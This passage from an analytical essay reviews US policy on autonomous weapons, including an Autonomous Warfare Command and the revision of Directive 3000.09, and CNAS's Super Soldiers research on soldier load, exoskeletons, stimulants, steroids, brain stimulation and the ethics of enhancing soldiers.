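The United States is organizing to build drones in the quantities that Brimley and colleagues had in mind. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Fish had wanted commands built around missions such as countering Russia, whereas this one is built around a class of equipment. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command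 requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. The 2018 report identified the same advantage in China's missiles. The mission statement covers building and sustaining unmanned forces but not who approves a strike.

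Hegseth has also pressed to field defenses against other countries' drones faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. Once fielded, a weapon that shoots down drones may also have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

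The Pentagon had a procedure for such decisions before Brimley and colleagues raised the question. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, and a later version, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve each engagement. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the 2017 drone report who was by then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

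The main safeguard is a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including those that protect a crewed base or ship from a sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision. American policy thus already allows for the problem of speed for defensive weapons. A swarm that hunts launchers without an operator's approval would need the senior review, but the directive does not forbid it.

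On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the senior review as a current requirement and listed revising it among the popular remedies.

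The memorandum gives only general direction. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, but also for reliable, controllable systems, with commanders accountable for how they are used. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, which a person can do without approving each shot. But nobody can monitor or correct a swarm that the enemy has cut off from its operators, so a strict reading would exclude the weapon that the 2018 report considered. The Pentagon could avoid this by treating limits set before launch, such as a time limit or a boundary, as control.

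Other changes point toward looser rules. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The Pentagon also adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the department took coercive action against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

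Some in Congress have pushed the other way. Vincent (2026) reported in June that a senator had asked the Pentagon what safeguards the new directive would contain for autonomous weapons and for software that recommends targets to people. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarizes the act's section on notification of waivers under the directive.

The senator's concern about recommendations points to a gap in the 2018 report, which treats target-finding software as intelligence analysis and raises the question of autonomy only for the drones, bombs and missiles that strike the targets. If software sorts through thousands of sensor readings and presents one launcher for approval, the person approving may have little basis for disagreeing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the memorandum, proposes treating the whole kill chain, from detection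 to strike, as a weapon system and changing the definition of autonomous weapons accordingly. A Just Security commentary on the pending update argued that the directive's definitions need tightening, because people routinely confuse its categories, but not an overhaul.

### For and against letting machines decide

The official case for fewer restraints rests mainly on competition. The White House memorandum states that rivals are using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight and that the United States must keep its technical lead. This is a serious argument where a few seconds decide the outcome, since a force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. The memorandum also presents AI as a way to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. That is a reason to use AI but not to drop human approval, because a person can approve a precise strike.

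Wood and Hamilton wrote that armies can adapt their drones and software within days, as the war in Ukraine has shown, and that a model works better if engineers retrain it on recent battlefield data. But small changes in the training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to detect, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. If so, officials cannot settle the 2018 report's question once for each weapon, because the software they approved may be out of date within weeks. Wood and Hamilton proposed placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that review runs alongside development. This may speed up a review, but it does not make it more independent, because the advisers would give input at the company's discretion.

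Opponents of autonomous weapons are more concerned with civilians and with who is responsible for a death. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (quoted in Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The 2018 report's scenario lends some support to this concern. If an enemy hides missiles in ordinary shipping containers, software searching for them must distinguish a disguised launcher from a truck carrying freight, and mistaking the truck for a launcher kills the driver. A weapon that defends a ship at sea against incoming missiles has an easier task, and there are usually fewer civilians nearby. The case for letting machines decide is therefore much stronger for defending against missiles and drones than for hunting mobile launchers, the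 mission that led Brimley and colleagues to swarms.

Governments have not agreed on rules for either. At a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva that month, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold, and activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Decisions there require consensus, so any country can still block the result.

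## The Super Soldiers study: load, exoskeletons and drugs

Infantry make up about 4 percent of the American military but have suffered 80 percent of its casualties since the Second World War, according to CNAS's *Emerging Technologies*. If those shares had held steady, an infantry soldier would have been almost 100 times as likely to become a casualty as anyone else in the force. Aircraft became safer over the same period because engineers could redesign them to handle more weight. The B-2 bomber is more than twice as heavy as the B-29 of the Second World War and cruises more than 2.5 times as fast. Engineers can't redesign soldiers this way, so the Army Research Laboratory wanted to know what else might help.

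Body armor saves many lives, but CNAS's *A Strategy for Enhancing Warfighter Survivability* (2018), the first report in the Super Soldiers series, lists three remaining weaknesses. Only the hard ceramic plates stop rifle bullets, so the face, neck, groin and limbs stay exposed. Armor also does little against the pressure wave from an explosion, which can injure the brain. More than 300,000 service members had suffered mild or moderate brain injuries since 2000, although falls and other accidents caused some of these. The third weakness is weight, and fixing the other two tends to make it worse. Computer modeling suggested that a helmet with a full face shield could cut blast pressure in the brain by up to 80 percent, but the shield would add to the soldier's load.

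### The Iron Triangle

The "Iron Triangle" is a term from ground vehicle design for the trade-off between lethality, mobility and protection. A vehicle can carry only so much weight, so adding armor means reducing its speed or weapons. CNAS's *The Soldier's Heavy Load* applies the idea to soldiers on foot, who have the added problem of fatigue.

Army doctrine limits the fighting load, which soldiers carry while maneuvering and shooting, to 48 pounds, and the approach load, which adds a rucksack for the march, to 72 pounds. The average Army load in a 2017 government audit was 119 pounds. Under a 50-pound limit, 32 pounds of torso armor leaves 18 pounds for everything else. An unloaded rifle, water, night vision, a grenade and one meal weigh 17.5 pounds, which leaves half a pound for a helmet and ammunition. The Army was already replacing that armor with a set that weighs 27 pounds including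 the helmet. With the same gear, the new set leaves 5.5 pounds for ammunition, a radio and batteries.

The evidence that weight slows soldiers is strong. In eight hours, troops can march almost 20 miles with 30 pounds, 15 miles with 70 pounds and less than 10 miles with 110 pounds. In another test, a 44-pound load added 15 percent to the time soldiers took to finish an obstacle course, and a 79-pound load added 41 percent. The effect on shooting is smaller. Soldiers in standard-fit armor took up to 7 seconds to engage five targets, compared with 6.3 seconds without armor.

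It is much less certain that soldiers carrying lighter loads are more likely to survive. "Super Soldiers" acknowledges that hardly any research connects load to results in combat, partly because Army researchers hesitate to test people under full combat loads for fear of injuries. Everyone agrees that armor plates can stop bullets, but no one has measured how many soldiers would avoid being hit if they could move faster. The paper therefore recommended a definitive study of load and combat effectiveness.

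They also wanted company commanders to have clear authority to leave some armor behind. Superiors and Congress can blame a commander if a soldier dies from a bullet that a missing plate would have stopped, but nobody may ever connect a death to the weight that slowed a patrol. Even with the authority, commanders would therefore have an incentive to keep the armor on unless their superiors also defended them afterward.

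### Why the authors favored exoskeletons

*Emerging Technologies* concludes that rigid exoskeletons are the only technology that could break the Iron Triangle. The alternatives each leave most of the weight on the soldier. Armor materials improved by only about 2.4 percent a year between the Gulf War and the war in Afghanistan, and since 2001 the Army has mostly used the gains for better protection. Robots can carry the rucksack, but soldiers must keep their weapons, ammunition and armor on them. Drugs and training can make soldiers somewhat stronger, but even if a soldier became 20 percent stronger and could carry 20 percent more, the 72-pound approach limit would rise only to about 86 pounds, 33 pounds below the average load.

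A rigid exoskeleton passes the weight through its own frame, so the load limit depends on the machine. The best example in 2018 was a full-body suit made by SARCOS, which could walk on level ground for eight hours carrying 160 pounds, about 40 pounds more than the average soldier carried. A soldier could use the extra capacity for heavier weapons or for armor that covers more of the body.

The difficulty is power. Infantry need a suit that lasts 24 to 72 hours, and one set of batteries weighs 30 pounds. *Super Soldiers* notes that a soldier could double the suit's endurance by carrying a spare set. The table extends this calculation to longer missions.

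| Hours of walking | Spare battery sets | Weight of spares | Left for other gear | Compared with a 120-pound load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 lb | 160 lb | 40 lb more |
| 16 | 1 | 30 lb | 130 lb | 10 lb more |
| 24 | 2 | 60 lb | 100 lb | 20 lb less |
| 72 | 8 | 240 lb | Nothing | Spares alone exceed the suit's capacity |

One spare set leaves 10 pounds for extra armor, but carrying two means leaving 20 pounds of ordinary equipment behind. The suit would still be useful then, because its frame would bear the other 100 pounds, but the soldier could not add armor. Soldiers do not walk for 24 hours without stopping, so a set might last longer in practice, though rough ground would probably drain it faster.

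The authors preferred a hybrid of a small engine and batteries. The soldier would use the engine on the march, then switch to batteries to approach the enemy quietly, perhaps for 45 to 120 minutes. They saw no fundamental obstacle to this, but it required quieter engines than existed. They did not expect batteries alone to improve enough for infantry combat within five to ten years.

Two military projects were under way. U.S. Special Operations Command was building TALOS, an armored suit for the first person through the door in a raid. Admiral William McRaven started the project after a special operator died in a raid. Raids are short and may begin near a power source, so they are an easier place to start than infantry patrols. But "Super Soldiers" also suggests sending an expendable robot through the door first, which would protect that person better than any suit. The Army was testing ONYX,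 a Lockheed Martin device that assists the knees. It ran for 8 to 16 hours, and officials thought troops might have it by 2021. In that form, it did not transfer weight to the ground, so it could reduce fatigue but could not break the Iron Triangle.

Soft exosuits need far less power, about 50 to 100 watts, because the wearer's own bones carry the load. In early experiments they reduced the energy needed for walking by 6 to 10 percent, but the weight of the suit increased it by 12 to 16 percent, for a net increase of 2 to 10 percent. Another study found a saving of 14 percent, but it compared the same suit switched on and off, which leaves out the energy needed to carry it. Results also varied between people. Some saved 15 to 20 percent even after accounting for the suit's weight, and others saved nothing. Until researchers know why, the Army can't tell which soldiers would benefit. Super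 Soldiers forecasts that near-term devices could save 5 to 10 percent, so its forecast depends on making the suits lighter or better matched to the wearer.

### Sleep, stimulants and steroids

The sixth report, CNAS's *Human Performance Enhancement* (2018), is about changing the soldier instead of the equipment. Scharre and Fish define enhancement broadly, including exercise, food and vaccines as well as drugs. Their most useful finding may be that soldiers do not sleep enough. Only a third of service members get seven or more hours a night. Another third get five or fewer, compared with 8 percent of civilian adults. In some military studies, sleep deprivation reduced mental performance by as much as 70 percent. Scharre and Fish partly blame Army culture, noting that no one tells soldiers to be tough and stop drinking water.

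Caffeine is the drug soldiers use most. It improves reaction time and alertness, with the greatest effect after about an hour, but does not improve marksmanship. A study of Navy SEALs found that it did not worsen their marksmanship either. Heavy use may contribute to the sleep problems that soldiers take it to overcome.

Militaries have long used stronger stimulants. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013), an ethics report funded by the Greenwall Foundation, cites a survey of 464 American fighter pilots from the 1991 Gulf War. Fifty-seven percent had taken the amphetamine Dexedrine at least once, and 61 percent of the users thought it essential to their missions. The Air Force banned amphetamines later that year and allowed them again in 1996. By 2018 it had also approved modafinil, a newer drug for narcolepsy, for crews of bombers and multi-seat fighters. An Army review of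 earlier studies found that both drugs improved alertness and judgment with fewer side effects than caffeine. Other studies found overconfidence and more risk-taking, but Scharre and Fish describe those results as mixed.

There is much less evidence on people who have slept well. Scharre and Fish cite a trial in which modafinil increased strong chess players' wins by 8 to 15 percent and methylphenidate, better known as Ritalin, by 6 to 15 percent. The players chose better moves because they spent longer on them, an average of 550 seconds instead of 437, not because the drugs made them think better. Scharre and Fish do not mention how the trial treated games that players lost by running out of time, which could change the size of the gain. The result is less encouraging for infantry, because soldiers under fire usually do not have the extra two minutes to think that a planner at headquarters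 might.

Steroids increase strength by roughly 5 to 20 percent, according to the same report. Part of the evidence comes from powerlifting, where records are 6 to 18 percent higher in competitions without drug testing. These records are a poor guide to what an ordinary soldier would gain, because they come from a few exceptional people and different lifters may enter each kind of event. Controlled experiments have also found strength gains, but generally at lower doses than athletes take. The harms include damage to the heart, liver and tendons, and greater aggression. Tendon damage would be a particular problem for a soldier carrying 119 pounds. Hard training lowers testosterone, so a less risky option is to measure soldiers' levels during it and restore them to normal when necessary.

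### Brain stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation applies a weak electric current to the head so that neurons fire more easily. In one Air Force study, it improved analysts' accuracy in searching images by about 25 percent. In another test, sleep-deprived soldiers who received stimulation did better overall than those who chewed caffeinated gum, partly because their mood and fatigue improved. The immediate side effects were mild, such as tingling or a metallic taste, but CNAS's report describes the long-term risks of regular use as essentially unknown.

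Halo, a company that sold a stimulation device, said on its product page that the device had improved pilot and sniper training in the armed forces by 50 percent. This is the most impressive number in this part of the report, but it deserves the least weight. Scharre and Fish attribute it to the company, yet they put it alongside the military studies and do not explain how it was measured. They add that Navy special operators had reportedly begun using the product. That is evidence of interest, not that the device works, because special operators try many things that may give them an edge.

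### The ethics of enhancing soldiers

Scharre and Fish argue that the reason sports ban doping, that it gives one competitor an unfair advantage, doesn't apply in war, where armies train and buy weapons precisely to gain unfair advantages. They ask whether the medical risk of a treatment is smaller than the operational risk it reduces. A drug with some side effects might be acceptable if it keeps a pilot from falling asleep over enemy territory. Because the risks of many treatments are poorly understood, they consider informed and voluntary consent critical.

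They adopt four criteria that Colonel Michael Russo of the Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory proposed for drugs that improve thinking, and extend them to other enhancements:

- The soldier has given informed consent.
- The treatment is safe for the intended operation.
- The dose and use fit the drug's intended function.
- Commanders have fully explored alternatives that do not involve drugs.

The last criterion is demanding. If two-thirds of service members sleep less than seven hours, partly because of Army culture, then the Army has not fully explored the alternatives to stimulants. It could still justify modafinil on a long mission where sleep is impossible, but it would be hard to justify for routine work at a base.

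Russo thought it would be unethical to give soldiers an appetite suppressant in place of meals the Army could have supplied. Lin and colleagues disagree, arguing that soldiers might be better off for a short time if they did not have to carry their food. This is another example of the Iron Triangle, and it shows why "alternative" is hard to define. Carrying the food avoids the need for a drug, but the extra weight has its own risks.

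They also give a numerical example in which a drug with a 20 percent chance of serious harm could be acceptable if it lowered the chance of comparable harm in combat by at least as much, say 30 percent. Nobody can yet do this calculation for most of the treatments in the CNAS report. The studies measure strength, reaction time or success in finding objects in images, and no one knows how many casualties a given improvement would prevent. The medical risks are just as uncertain where there is little research on healthy people. Scharre and Fish's test is therefore a good reason for more research, which is mostly what they recommend, but it cannot yet justify giving soldiers steroids or regular brain stimulation.

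### Whether a soldier can refuse

Scharre and Fish concede that soldiers are vulnerable to real or perceived coercion by their commanders. They think the right procedures can deal with this but do not describe any in detail. Lin and colleagues give an example of how a procedure can fail. Navy pilots who took Dexedrine had to sign a form stating that the decision was voluntary and that they could not be punished for refusing. The form also stated that a commander might find a pilot who refused unfit to fly the mission, a risk few people would take after spending years learning to fly for the Navy.

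Pressure also comes from other soldiers. Someone who refuses a drug may shift risk onto the rest of the unit, and members of special forces may push themselves to accept almost anything. Lin and colleagues conclude that consent cannot count for as much in the military as in civilian medicine. They would rely more on outside checks, such as doctors willing to object and an independent panel of legal and ethical experts with security clearances. This seems more realistic than hoping to remove the pressure, since a panel can reject a dangerous treatment even when every soldier agrees to it.

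Brown's *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* summarizes an April 2023 conference organized by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, without naming who said what. Some participants wondered why the military needs soldiers' consent for a treatment when it orders them into danger without asking. One answer is that danger in combat usually ends with the mission, while a change to the body may not. Other participants thought informed consent to some enhancements was impossible because nobody can know in advance what life with them is like.

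Scharre and Fish do not discuss what happens when an enhanced soldier leaves the military. Lin and colleagues argue that enhancements should be temporary or easy to reverse where possible, partly because lasting side effects would also affect families who never volunteered. Most participants at the 2023 conference likewise preferred the reversible option when two enhancements carried similar risks. But taking out a brain implant might affect memory or personality, and removing an enhancement that had also repaired an old injury would bring the injury back. Participants doubted that the existing system of care for veterans could cope with such cases. The exoskeleton, which Scharre and Fish considered the most promising technology, avoids most of these difficulties because the soldier can take it off, and this makes it one of the easiest to defend ethically.

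Fairness matters inside an army, even if it doesn't between enemies. Lin and colleagues ask whether a soldier should be promoted for results that came largely from a drug others could not get. Their answer depends on the risk, since a volunteer for a dangerous treatment may deserve something in return. Participants in Brown's account had a more serious worry, that commanders would send enhanced soldiers on more dangerous missions. Enhancement might then help the army win without making the soldier safer. Something similar has already happened with armor, where better materials led to more protection and heavier loads. Stronger soldiers, or soldiers in exoskeletons, might just carry more.

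### After 2018

The CNAS study called for the Army to be ready to buy a lower-body exoskeleton or exosuit in five years (2023) and a full-body exoskeleton in ten (2028). *Pentagon looks to exoskeletons to build 'super-soldiers'* (Stewart, 2018) reported that the Army was already spending millions of dollars on Lockheed's technology. Lockheed had licensed it from B-TEMIA, a Canadian company that first developed it for people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis. In September 2022 the Army was still at an early stage with exoskeletons for carrying the wounded, and *Evaluation of Litter Carriage Performance and Post-Carry Fatigue Effects* (Madison, 2022) offered preliminary design considerations for them. At the 2023 conference, some participants were skeptical because of high-profile failures of exoskeleton programs, while another still considered external robotics the most practical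 kind of enhancement.

Soldiers' loads remain a problem. In March 2026, Chief Warrant Officer Aaron McClendon argued that the Army should put mobility ahead of excessive protection and equipment as it prepares for large-scale war, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Weight of War and Reclaiming Combat Agility* (2026). He made much the same case as *The Soldier's Heavy Load*, that heavier equipment tires soldiers and makes them less lethal.

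American policy on enhancement also seems to have changed little since 2018, when Scharre and Fish complained that military research was small in scale and the Army's approach was ad hoc. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, found that the United States led in the underlying science but had no unified strategy for turning it into military equipment. They proposed an initiative run from the White House, more money for exoskeletons and brain interfaces, and ethical limits shared with allies. They also warned that a soldier whose exoskeleton battery dies during a mission could be worse off than one who had trained to carry the load unaided.

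Davis and colleagues rely more than Scharre and Fish do on competition with China and Russia, which they describe as more willing to take ethical risks. That competition is a stronger reason to fund research and watch what rivals do than to accept a particular treatment, because a Chinese program does not make a drug any safer for an American soldier. Davis and colleagues want designers to build in consent and reversibility from the start, and they recognize that soldiers may not feel free to refuse if refusing could hurt their careers.
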